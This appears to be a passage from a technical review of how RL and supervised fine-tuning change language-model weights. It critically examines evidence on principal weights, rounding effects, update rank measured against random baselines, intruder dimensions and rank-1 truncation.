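If the changes were spread at random, the shares in the last two columns would both be 10%. In DeepScaleR, principal weights changed about half as often as chance would predict, and low-magnitude weights three times as often. *The Path Not Taken* found the same tendencies and interprets them as RL avoiding high curvature. It uses principal weights as a proxy for high curvature, because calculating curvature directly takes a lot of compute for models that write long chains of reasoning. The justification for this proxy is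 that disturbing these weights sharply reduced reasoning performance in earlier experiments.

Rounding alone could produce both tendencies. Small weights need smaller updates to reach a new bf16 value, so they would make up most of the visible changes. Principal weights tend to be large, so updates would appear to avoid them.

One test in *The Path Not Taken* excluded weights that are both principal and low-magnitude, to separate the two groups. RL's changes then overlapped even less with the remaining principal weights. But these were the larger principal weights, whose changes rounding is most likely to hide. A fair test would compare principal and other weights of the same size, or measure the changes in fp32 master weights.

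The shares also approach 10% automatically as updates become denser. An update that changes 97% of all weights has to include most of the principal weights, so their share of the update must be between about 7.2% and 10.3%. JustRL's shares are close to those of the SFT runs, which suggests that the size of an update matters more here than the training method. These figures also don't support the claim in *The Path Not Taken* that SFT targets principal weights, since no SFT share is above chance.

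The arrangement of the changed weights is better evidence that the starting model influences where changes land. The weights that changed most consistently across five RL runs from the same model formed stripes along rows of the query, key and value matrices and along columns of the output matrix. In a separate run, the stripes had appeared by step 240 and were in the same places at step 1,200. Rounding might still contribute to the stripes if some rows contain smaller weights than others. The type of feedback seems to matter less than the starting model. Yu and colleagues found that 52% of the weights changed by DeepScaleR's RL also changed when the same starting model learned from DeepScaleR by on-policy distillation, compared with 17% expected by chance.

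### Scrambling the pretrained matrices

A more direct test is to alter the pretrained matrices and see whether the changes move. *The Path Not Taken* does this in a way that leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. In an attention block, the output matrix $W_O$ acts on a weighted combination $C$ of the vectors that the value matrix produces. Multiplying by a rotation matrix $R$ on both sides of this connection cancels out, because $RR^\top$ is the identity:

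$$(CR)(W_O R)^\top = C\,RR^\top W_O^\top = C\,W_O^\top$$

The individual weights change, but the block computes the same function. The second alteration reorders the attention heads, the units that work in parallel in an attention block. It moves each head's rows and columns together, so the model still computes the same function.

The experiment rotated and reordered layer 20 of Qwen3-4B-Base and only rotated layer 25. After RL, the positions of the changed weights in those two layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as chance would predict. The overlap stayed high in every other layer, as it did between two ordinary runs.

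This shows that the locations of the changed weights depend on the pretrained weights and not just on the data or the algorithm. It is presented as causal evidence that the model's geometry steers the updates, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Reordering the heads moves every weight to a new position, so comparing positions would show little overlap even if RL changed exactly the same weights as before.

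Rotation has a similar problem. It turns the strong directions but leaves the singular values unchanged, so the curvature is still there in different coordinates. With SGD and no rounding, training the rotated model would be the same run written in those coordinates. The positions of the changed weights could still differ completely, because a change to one weight in the original model would be spread over many in the rotated one. Rotation also changes which weights are small, and so which ones visibly change after rounding. The experiment would be better evidence about steering if it checked whether RL avoids the *new* principal weights in the rotated layers, and if it compared the reordered layers after returning the heads to their original order.

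### Training only chosen weights

Another way to test the theory is to freeze some weights and see how much worse the model learns. *The Path Not Taken* chose groups of weights from the pretrained R1-Qwen alone, before any RL, and trained only those. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
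| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Low-magnitude | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Low-magnitude or not principal | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training the principal weights gave the worst results at both points, and the model's outputs moved away from the starting model's more slowly. Training the other half gave scores about 1.5 points higher. The ordering fits the theory, but the gaps are small. After 320 steps, training the low-magnitude weights alone gave a score half a point higher than training a larger group that contained all of them, which gives some idea of the noise.

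The runs also used a very low learning rate of 0.000001, so a model that trains only its principal weights may learn slowly because rounding hides small updates to them. Repeating those runs with a higher learning rate would test this. A much higher rate let Adewuyi and colleagues match full RL while training only a random 1% of the weights.

PiSSA can be used to test the same idea with low-rank adapters. Standard LoRA initializes its adapter with one random matrix and one matrix of zeros. PiSSA instead moves the strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrix into the trainable adapter and freezes the rest. If RL has to avoid changing those directions, PiSSA should work poorly for RL.

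*The Path Not Taken* compared PiSSA and LoRA on R1-Qwen at three ranks and three learning rates, for 200 steps each. PiSSA had no clear advantage in any setting, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early while LoRA remained more stable. A smaller comparison on a 3B Llama model gave the same result. However, PiSSA's matrices usually start with larger entries than LoRA's, and the effect of changing one matrix in a product depends on the size of the other. The same learning rate can therefore change the full weight matrix more under PiSSA. The collapses may have come from overly large steps, and comparing the methods at equal update sizes would show whether the directions also matter.

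### Is learning outside steep directions special to RL?

The theory contrasts RL with SFT, but supervised training may also make most of its progress outside high-curvature directions. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, however, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) suggested that learning might happen mostly within these directions. They found that gradients soon line up with the few directions in which the training loss curves most steeply. A classifier has about as many of these directions as classes.

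Researchers later tested this on small image and text classifiers. They trained with SGD until the gradient lay almost entirely in the steep directions, then changed the steps in one of two ways. When they kept only the part of each step in those directions, the loss stopped falling. When they removed that part instead, training worked as well as before.

A simple loss with two weights shows how this can happen:

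$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + y^2)$$

At $x = 0.01$ and $y = 1$, the gradient is (10, 1), so it points almost entirely along $x$. But $x$ contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while $y$ contributes 0.5. The point is near the floor of a narrow valley that slopes gently along $y$. Noise from small batches keeps pushing the point up the steep sides, and the gradient mostly corrects for this. The useful progress is along $y$. When the researchers removed the noise by using the whole dataset for each step, the gradient no longer aligned with the steep directions. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* accepts that steps in the steep directions make no meaningful progress on the loss, but argues that fluctuations along them explain how training reaches less steep regions.

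The result doesn't transfer directly to RL on language models, because the networks were small and the steep directions of a loss differ from the strong directions of a weight matrix. But it shows that learning can happen outside steep directions without rewards or on-policy data, so finding such learning in RL would not be enough to distinguish RL from SFT.

### Measuring sensitivity directly

Zhang and colleagues estimated curvature itself, one weight at a time, instead of using principal weights as a stand-in. For weight $i$, they measured

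$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

which is high if a small change to the weight strongly affects the probability of the model's own answers. They proved that the expected gradient for each weight is at most $\sqrt{F_i}$ times a factor that depends on the training method. For RL with rewards of 0 and 1, this factor is at most 0.5. For SFT with a single demonstrated answer per prompt, to which the model gives probability $p$, it is $\sqrt{1/p - 1}$. That is 1 for an answer with probability 0.5 and about 32 for one with probability 0.001, so unfamiliar answers can produce much larger gradients.

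Most weights have low sensitivity on the model's own answers. A weight affects the choice of the next token only if it raises some likely tokens more than others. After "She bought a pair of", a weight that raises "shoes" and "boots" equally barely changes the choice between them. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average sensitivity was 16% of what it would have been if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, and it fell to 4% over 1,000 steps of RL.

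Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest sensitivity included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the most sensitive weights and froze the rest. Training 0.1% of the weights recovered 85% of full training's improvement on MATH-500, and training 5% recovered 99%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights did much worse.

If RL had to avoid high-curvature weights, training only those weights should have failed. This can still be reconciled with the measurements of changed weights, because Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size, so weights with large gradients don't necessarily move further, and rounding makes changes to small weights easier to see. Principal weights may also be a poor proxy for sensitive ones. Measuring how much the two groups overlap would be useful and should be practical, since estimating sensitivity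 in this 1.7B model took only 800 prompts with one answer each.

### Where solutions exist and where training goes

TinyLoRA trains only combinations of each matrix's strongest directions and still improves accuracy. This seems to contradict the three-gate theory even more directly, but the two may both be right, because restricted training can find a solution that unrestricted training would not reach. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, and the loss is $(a + 3b - 1)^2$. Gradient descent moves $b$ three times as fast as $a$ and stops at $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.3$. If $b$ is frozen at zero, it stops at $a = 1$ instead. The loss is zero in both cases, so a weight that changes little in unrestricted training can still be enough to solve the problem when trained alone.

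Comparing checkpoints shows which updates unrestricted training made, while freezing weights tests whether other updates would also have worked. The success of TinyLoRA and of training only sensitive weights is therefore compatible with full RL mostly making different updates, but not with the stronger claim that updates along the principal directions are inherently harmful in RL. TinyLoRA is confined to the strongest directions, whereas PiSSA only starts in them, so the directions alone can't explain why PiSSA collapsed.

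## Measuring the rank of an update against noise

TinyLoRA and PiSSA both start from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix. The update also has strong and weak directions, and researchers disagree about how many it uses. Some describe dense updates as nearly full-rank, while others find that a few directions stand out. Both descriptions can fit the same matrix because rank can be measured in several ways. Each measure is hard to interpret without knowing the value it would give for a random matrix.

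### Five measures of rank

Take an $m \times n$ update with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, where $r$ is the smaller of $m$ and $n$ and therefore the highest possible rank. Each direction has a share of the energy, $p_i$, and a share of the summed singular values, $q_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} \qquad\qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Altaf compared five measures based on these quantities. The last column of the table shows the value of each measure for a matrix with 100 singular values, where one is 10 and the other 99 are 1.

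| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of $\sigma_i \ge 0.01\,\sigma_1$ | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank (eRank) | $\exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\right)$ | 88 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest $k$ with $p_1 + \dots + p_k \ge 0.9$ | 81 |
| Participation ratio | $1 / \sum_i p_i^2$ | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2 = 1/p_1$ | 2.0 |

The example matrix has a total energy of 100 + 99 = 199. All its singular values exceed a hundredth of the largest, so the threshold count is 100. Reaching 90% of the energy, or 179.1, needs 81 directions, because the strongest contributes 100 and 80 of the weak ones contribute the rest. The stable rank is 199/100 = 1.99, because the strongest direction has half the energy. eRank stays high because it uses the singular values instead of their squares, and the strongest direction has only 9% of their sum.

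These answers are all correct, since the matrix has 100 directions and one of them dominates. But the threshold count depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 1% to 11% of the strongest direction would reduce the count in the example from 100 to 1.

Three of the measures belong to a single family, the Rényi ranks:

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^\alpha\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

$R_\alpha$ counts every non-zero direction equally at $\alpha = 0$, equals the participation ratio at $\alpha = 2$, and approaches the stable rank as $\alpha \to \infty$. An update's rank should be judged by how far each measure falls below its value for a matrix without structure. A stable rank far below the plain rank is not in itself a finding about fine-tuning, because $R_\alpha$ never increases with $\alpha$ for any matrix.

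### What a random matrix scores

A random matrix is a natural baseline because it has no preferred directions. If its entries are independent with variance 1, its total energy is about $mn$, and random matrix theory puts its largest singular value close to $\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n}$. Dividing the energy by the square of that value gives the stable rank:

$$\text{stable rank} \approx \frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

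For a square matrix, this is a quarter of the maximum rank, or 1,024 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. For the 4,864 by 896 MLP matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it is 49% of the maximum. Multiplying every entry by the same number changes none of the five measures, so the baseline works for updates of any magnitude, but it must have the same shape as the update.

A large square random matrix has a participation ratio of half the maximum rank, and about 51% of its directions hold 90% of its energy. Finding that half of an update's directions hold 90% of its energy is therefore not evidence of concentration, since pure noise would give the same result.

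For the models he trained himself, Altaf used the difference between two random initialisations of the same model as the noise baseline. The stable rank of this difference was within 0.01 of the formula's value for every matrix shape. For released models, he instead drew one random matrix of the same shape as each update.

### Earlier reports of high rank

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) measured the 90% energy rank of updates to Llama-2-7B from full training on up to 20 billion tokens of code. At the earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the rank was already 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter, and it rose with more training.

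They also examined one 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix. About 2,000 directions held 90% of its energy, both before and after training, and the singular values of the update followed a similar curve. Adding weak random noise to a weight matrix produced much the same curve as full fine-tuning, so they saw nothing extraordinary in the fine-tuning curve.

Random matrix theory predicts a 90% energy rank of about 2,090 for a random matrix of that shape. By this measure, the pretrained matrix is hardly distinguishable from noise, although it plainly contains structure learned in pretraining. A 90% energy rank close to that of noise is therefore weak evidence that an update is unstructured. Shape may also partly explain why MLP updates had higher rank than attention updates. Llama-2-7B has square attention matrices and rectangular MLP matrices, and a rectangular random matrix spreads its energy more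 evenly than a square one.

Biderman and colleagues analysed only this long training on code, which they call continued pretraining. They suggest that fine-tuning on instructions might produce lower ranks.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe RL updates as "nearly full-rank". The average rank of the updates they measured was 99.4% of the maximum for DeepSeekMath 7B, 99.8% for Tulu 3 8B (DPO), 99.5% for Eurus-2 7B (PRIME) and 99.2% for a Llama-3 8B model trained with KTO.

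The paper doesn't state how strong a direction must be to count toward the rank. Common software libraries set this cutoff by the precision of the arithmetic. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in fp32, the default is about 0.05% of the strongest direction, and a random matrix would have roughly 99.9% of full rank. If the paper used such a default, its figures show that the stored updates are not exactly low-rank. They don't show how evenly the energy is spread across directions, since one direction could hold 99% of it without affecting the count.

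### A few strong directions and a long tail

Altaf fine-tuned every attention and MLP weight of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples, keeping the weights in fp32. The table gives each measure as a fraction of the maximum rank, averaged over the model's 168 matrices.

| Measure | SFT update | Noise | Update below noise by | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.976 |
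| eRank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.846 |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 25% | 0.590 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 50% | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.178 |

All five measures distinguish the update from noise, but the size of the difference varies greatly between them. Someone who saw only the 97.3% figure would probably conclude that fine-tuning had changed the matrices diffusely, as Altaf did at first. But even that conclusion depends on the cutoff for the threshold count. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the strongest direction widens the gap between the update and noise from 2% to 18%, and there is no good reason to prefer either cutoff.

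The update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. There are so many weak directions that together they hold most of the energy, which keeps the counting measures high. The strong directions lower the stable rank. More than one strong direction contributes to this, since leaving out the top direction of every matrix raises the update's stable rank only to 0.126, compared with 0.440 for noise treated the same way.

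In SmolLM2-360M, a smaller model, the contrast was greater. The SFT update had a threshold count of 0.951 but a stable rank of 0.025, which is 14 times lower than for noise. Stable rank also varied within a model. In Qwen, it was 0.032 for the update to the query matrices and 0.251 for the value matrices, so an average over the whole model hides large differences between matrix types.

Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of released models with up to eight billion weights. The stable rank of their updates was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. There can still be many strong directions, though. On average, each matrix in the Qwen3-8B update had 243 singular values larger than any in a random matrix of equal size and shape.

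A low stable rank shows that an update has structure, but not that the structure is useful. Pretrained weights and the difference between the two unrelated OLMo models also had stable ranks well below that of noise. Fine-tuning on text with scrambled word order gave a lower stable rank than fine-tuning on instructions.

RL updates have a similar profile. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, plotted the singular values of updates from RL with verifiable rewards. The first was notably large, the next few fell quickly, and the rest, which held almost all the energy, declined at a nearly constant rate.

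The steady decline in the update's singular values has been interpreted as a sign that training produced the tail systematically and that it isn't random noise. That inference is doubtful, because the singular values of a random matrix also decline almost linearly over most of their range. A better test would be to plot each update's singular values beside those of a random matrix with the same shape and energy.

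The way gradients form offers a plausible reason for the overall shape. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix has rank 1:

$$\nabla_W = \delta\, x^\top$$

Here $x$ is the input to the matrix, and $\delta$ measures how sensitive the token's probability is to each of the matrix's outputs. Training adds up many of these rank-1 matrices. Directions that recur across tokens can accumulate and become strong, while the rest would form a tail of weaker directions. Ye and colleagues cite the rank-1 gradients as support for the dominance of one direction, but this inference is too strong, because a sum of many rank-1 matrices can have any rank. Altaf also suggests that the strong directions in updates come from the gradients, but he did not test this.

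### High rank created by rounding

Rounding can turn a low-rank update into a full-rank one. Suppose training adds 0.00003 to every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which is a rank-1 update. If the weights are stored in bf16 both before and after the update, those above about 0.0078 in magnitude round back to their old values, while smaller ones move by roughly 0.00003.

Small and large weights are usually mixed together, so the stored difference has zeros scattered among nearly equal numbers. If 30% of the weights are small and randomly placed, the difference has about 99% of full rank under a typical library's default cutoff. One strong direction remains from the original update, so the stable rank is only about 3, and the other directions exist only because of rounding.

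To find out how much of a real update could have this origin, Altaf simulated the rounding error. He gave each weight a random error of up to half the gap between neighbouring bf16 values, independently for the two checkpoints. Call the resulting error matrix $E$, the true update $T$ and the stored update $T + E$. Their singular values satisfy

$$\sigma_i(T + E) \le \sigma_i(T) + \sigma_1(E)$$

If the true update had only $k$ directions, $\sigma_{k+1}(T)$ would be zero, and every stored direction after the first $k$ would have a strength of at most $\sigma_1(E)$, the *rounding floor*. Rounding alone can't produce a direction stronger than this floor, but a weaker direction could be real or come from rounding.

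| Update | Size relative to weights | Threshold count | Stable rank (noise) | Directions above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base to released model | 8.4% | 0.980 | 0.082 (0.373) | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 0.969 | 0.051 (0.432) | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.4% | 0.908 | 0.012 (0.336) | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL stage | 0.3% | 0.922 | 0.013 (0.336) | 3% |

The OLMo RL update has 92% of full rank when measured by threshold count, but only 3% of its directions are stronger than rounding alone could produce. Its very low stable rank is consistent with a few real directions plus rounding error. For most of the other released pairs, 91% to 100% of directions are stronger than rounding could produce, so rounding matters mainly for small updates.

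The simulation probably overestimates the noise floor, because it treats the rounding errors in the two checkpoints as independent. If a weight barely moves, it rounds to the same value in both checkpoints and the errors cancel. In the attention and MLP matrices of the OLMo models, 39% of the weights are identical before and after DPO, and 52% before and after RL. The share of directions above the true floor is therefore likely to be higher than the simulation suggests.

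Mukherjee and colleagues also measured rank in bf16 checkpoints with many unchanged weights, so rounding may partly explain their "nearly full-rank" result. Nobody seems to have calculated the noise floor from rounding for those models. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports high-rank noise from low-precision training in checkpoints of the robot-control model GR00T.

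Measuring the fp32 master weights would largely remove the problem. The updates would probably still not measure as low-rank, because Altaf's own SFT updates had a threshold count of 95 to 97% even though the stored weights were not rounded. But those were SFT updates to small models, so an equally clean measurement of a large RL update would be valuable.

### Why the rank of the whole weight matrix is uninformative

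Some researchers measure the rank of the weight matrix $W$ before and after training instead of the rank of the update. In *Timber* (2025), Taiqiang Wu and colleagues did this for released Llama and Qwen models. They found that the effective rank (eRank) stayed at about 85% of the maximum and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial.

Altaf reproduced the measurement and then replaced the real update $\Delta W$ with a random one of the same size:

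$$W_{\text{random}} = W + G\,\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert G \rVert}$$

where $G$ is a matrix of random numbers. He did this separately for every attention and MLP matrix in Qwen3-0.6B and tested the resulting models on GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in eRank of $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base + random update (two draws) | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% (first draw) |
| Base + real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
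| Instruct model (base + real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

The random updates destroyed most of the model's mathematical ability but changed eRank by only half a percent, so a nearly unchanged eRank doesn't show whether an update was useful or harmful. Across seven pairs of base and instruct models, neither the real update nor a random one changed eRank by more than 0.5%. The random updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones, but that difference is visible only when both are measured.

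The random update in the table's third row has the same singular values as the real one. All five measures depend only on singular values, so they give both updates the same rank. But the real update produced a working assistant, while the random one broke the model. An update's effect depends on which directions it uses, and no measure of rank captures that.

Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that ran past the length limit, as 29 to 59% did with the random updates and 5% did with the base model. Among the answers that finished, 7 to 8% were right with the random updates, compared with 63% with the base model. The test covers one model and one task, and the updates were large, with a norm 12.7% of that of the weights. A random update as small as a typical RL update would probably do far less damage.

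Comparing the full list of singular values has the same weakness. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) studied 12 series of models at successive stages of SFT and RL. They treated each matrix's singular values as a vector and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after training. It was above 0.9999 at every stage, so they concluded that post-training leaves the singular values effectively unchanged.

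For small updates, however, a cosine this high is guaranteed. A standard inequality says that the vector of singular values can't move further than the matrix itself. If the update's norm is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the norm of the weights, then

$$\cos\big(\sigma(W),\, \sigma(W + \Delta W)\big) \ge \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the cosine is at least 0.99995, even for a random update. Many RL updates have a smaller $\varepsilon$, so their high cosines carry no information about RL. For an SFT update with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the inequality guarantees only 0.995, so a measured 0.9999 is slightly more informative. Altaf's experiment suggests that a random update might also come close to 0.9999.

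### Intruder dimensions

The singular vectors of the whole weight matrix can be more informative than its singular values. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) used them to show that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights differently, even when the models perform equally well on the training task.

They computed the singular value decomposition of each matrix before and after training, and compared each of the ten strongest output directions after training with every output direction from before. An *intruder dimension* is a direction $y_j$ that resembles none of the old directions $x_i$:

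$$\max_i\, \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is a choice, and the researchers tried a range of values. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector can be nearly orthogonal to every direction in a complete set, with a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

LoRA models often had intruder dimensions among their ten strongest directions, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did. In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared with LoRA ranks up to at least 256. They were absent in a model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048, a rank that gives the adapter enough directions to behave much like full fine-tuning. PiSSA and three other LoRA variants also produced intruder dimensions.

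A low-rank update concentrates all its energy in a few directions. If an update of norm 10 has rank 1, its single direction has strength 10. If the same energy is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each has strength 0.16. A new direction of strength 10 may rank among the top directions of the pretrained matrix, while one of strength 0.16 normally has little effect on them. Full fine-tuning updates are more concentrated than noise, but most of their energy is still spread over a tail of weaker directions. This fits the absence of intruders (new directions that rank among the top ones) after full fine-tuning.

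Shuttleworth and colleagues also calculated the effective rank of the updates, but it did not explain the differences in behaviour. The number of intruders explained more. Across RoBERTa models trained with different learning rates, it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on text like that used in pretraining. In LLaMA2-7B the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task.

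To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. In the rank-16 version, the same reduction removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength increased forgetting instead. Intruders therefore contribute to forgetting, but a low-rank adapter may also depend on them for the new task.

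An update can therefore have low rank and still disturb a model's earlier abilities, although LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning in these experiments. Intruders may also help identify how a released model was trained. If developers add an adapter to the original weights and save the result in bf16, rounding can make the update look full-rank, but a strong new direction should still be visible.

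## Testing how much of an update the new behaviour needs

Since no measure of rank captures what an update does to a model, researchers also test this directly by truncation. They delete all but the strongest directions of a finished update and check what the model can still do:

1. Split each matrix's update into directions ordered by strength, $\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$.
2. Keep only the first $k$ terms. Call the result $\Delta W^{(k)}$.
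3. Optionally, multiply it by a factor $\alpha$ that restores the norm of the original update.
4. Add it to the base model's weights, and test both the new behaviour and the old abilities.

The rescaling factor is

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W^{(k)}\rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}}$$

For $k = 1$, the rescaling factor is the square root of the stable rank. If an update has a stable rank of 25, truncating it to one direction and rescaling makes that direction five times as strong as it was in the original update.

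### Keeping one direction per matrix

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only one direction of each matrix's update and rescaled it. Their main experiments used eight models and seven training methods: five RL algorithms (PPO, GRPO and three relatives), SFT and distillation. After RL, the truncated models kept on average 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. They lagged slightly at early checkpoints but caught up later.

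The result extends a little beyond mathematics. A 4B model learned a simple form of poker by playing against itself. With its full update, it won 65% of games against a Gemini model, and with only one direction of the update kept in each matrix, it won 62%.

"One direction" means one per matrix, so storing them all still takes as many numbers as a rank-1 LoRA, or about three million for an 8B Llama model. The paper also reports results for "Rank-1%", which is easy to confuse with rank 1 but keeps the top 1% of directions, or about 41 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

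The 99.17% is a ratio of accuracies, although the abstract presents it as a share of the gains. With $a_0$ for the base model's accuracy, $a_{\text{full}}$ for the trained model's and $a_k$ for the truncated model's, the two measures are

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{a_k}{a_{\text{full}}} \qquad\qquad \text{share of gain} = \frac{a_k - a_0}{a_{\text{full}} - a_0}$$

Suppose training raises accuracy from 70% to 80% and the truncated model reaches 79.3%. The truncated model then has 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy but 93% of the gain from training. The untrained model's relative accuracy is already 87.5%, rather than zero.

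The finding still holds after this correction, but it is weaker. If a model improves from 73.9% to 88.5%, keeping 99.17% of its final accuracy means keeping 95% of the gain. The two measures get closer as the gain grows. The share of the gain is also noisy when the gain is small. With one answer to each of 500 problems, a score near 79% has a standard error of 1.8 points, almost a fifth of a ten-point gain.

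### How a nearly full-rank update can work at rank 1

In a model that Cai and colleagues trained by RL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the strongest direction had on average 19.3% of the update's norm, and so less than 4% of its squared norm. Ye and colleagues, whose RL updates also had a long tail of weaker directions, argue that the strongest direction would be too weak to have an effect without rescaling.

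Rescaling multiplies a direction with 19.3% of the norm by about five, so the truncated model moves much further along that direction than training did. When Cai and colleagues varied the multiplier, accuracy rose quickly and peaked at about 0.7 of the full rescaling, which would still be 3.6 times the trained strength.

A direction with little of an update's energy can also have a large effect on inputs that align with it. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 update of norm 1 might have a strongest direction of strength 0.193 and a remainder that behaves like random numbers. The random part turns an input of length 1 into an output of length about 0.98/64, or 0.015. If the input has a cosine of 0.5 with the strongest direction, that direction adds an output of length 0.097, over six times as much. For an unrelated input, with a typical cosine of 1/64, it adds only 0.003, less than the random part.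 Truncation could therefore preserve behaviour on mathematics problems while changing it elsewhere.

Cai and colleagues also added other single directions to the base model. The strongest direction worked best, but several other strong ones also helped substantially. If many directions have similar effects, amplifying any one of them may compensate for the loss of the others, so the success of one doesn't show that the rest had no effect.

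The direction seems to work partly by starting a different style of answer. When Cai and colleagues gave the base model the first 20 tokens of the truncated model's solutions and let it continue alone, its accuracy came close to that of the fully trained model. The RL models' word choices differed from the base model's mostly at openings such as "Alright" and turning points such as "But" and "Wait". One direction per matrix may be enough for a change like this if the base model can already do the mathematics that follows.

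Ye and colleagues tested whether a LoRA restricted to rank 1 from the start finds the same direction that truncation extracts from full training. They found that the output directions agreed better than the input directions, and that the overall similarity was near zero. But the formula they give for overall similarity can't support the second finding, because it uses the norm of the two matrices' entry-by-entry product, whereas a cosine would use the sum of that product's entries. Even two identical rank-1 matrices of this size would typically score below 0.001.

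### Does truncation fail for supervised fine-tuning?

Cai and colleagues describe the success of rank-1 truncation as distinctive of RL, because the same test failed badly after SFT and distillation. They later added DPO and on-policy distillation, which fell in between. The accuracies here are relative to each fully trained model on MATH-500:

| Training | Average norm of update | Strongest direction's share of norm | Accuracy with 1 direction | With 50% of directions | With 90% |
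|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 12.3% | 46.8% |
| Distillation on fixed answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 23.3% |

The rows are sorted by update size, and accuracy falls from each row to the next. The update's concentration explains accuracy less well, since the strongest direction has a larger share of the norm after distillation on fixed answers than after DPO.

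Rescaling probably causes much of the failure. The SFT update is about 1,000 times as large as the RL update, and rescaling gives one direction in each matrix the norm of the whole update, making that direction about 13 times as strong as it was after training. The resulting model scored far below the base model, which reached 62% on MATH-500 after only 5% of an RL run. Losing what SFT taught should return a model to roughly its base score, so the truncated update must have damaged the model. Repeating the SFT test without rescaling, or with several smaller multipliers, would show how much of the new skill one direction contains.

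The figures for keeping 90% of directions are harder to explain, because rescaling hardly matters there. Altaf deleted the weakest 17% of directions from the post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B and found no measurable loss on 300 GSM8K problems. It would be surprising if deleting the weakest 10% generally halved an SFT model's accuracy.

### Do weights move in straight lines?

If one direction dominates a finished update, training may have moved along it from the start, in which case it should be possible to predict the end of a run early. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training, leaving out weights that never changed. Across 12 RL set-ups with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the median $R^2$ (the share of a weight's variation that the line explains) was between 0.73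 and 0.87. Replacing AdamW with SGD or raising the learning rate tenfold made little difference.

An SFT run had a median $R^2$ against time of only 0.43, but it used a learning rate 1,000 times the usual one for RL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. A more helpful baseline is a weight that wanders at random, which would have an average $R^2$ of about 0.44. By this measure, the SFT weights are hardly distinguishable from random wandering, while the RL weights do show a trend.

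Wang and colleagues explain the trend through the expected gradient. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model is right with probability $p$, the expected gradient is

$$g = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\; v$$

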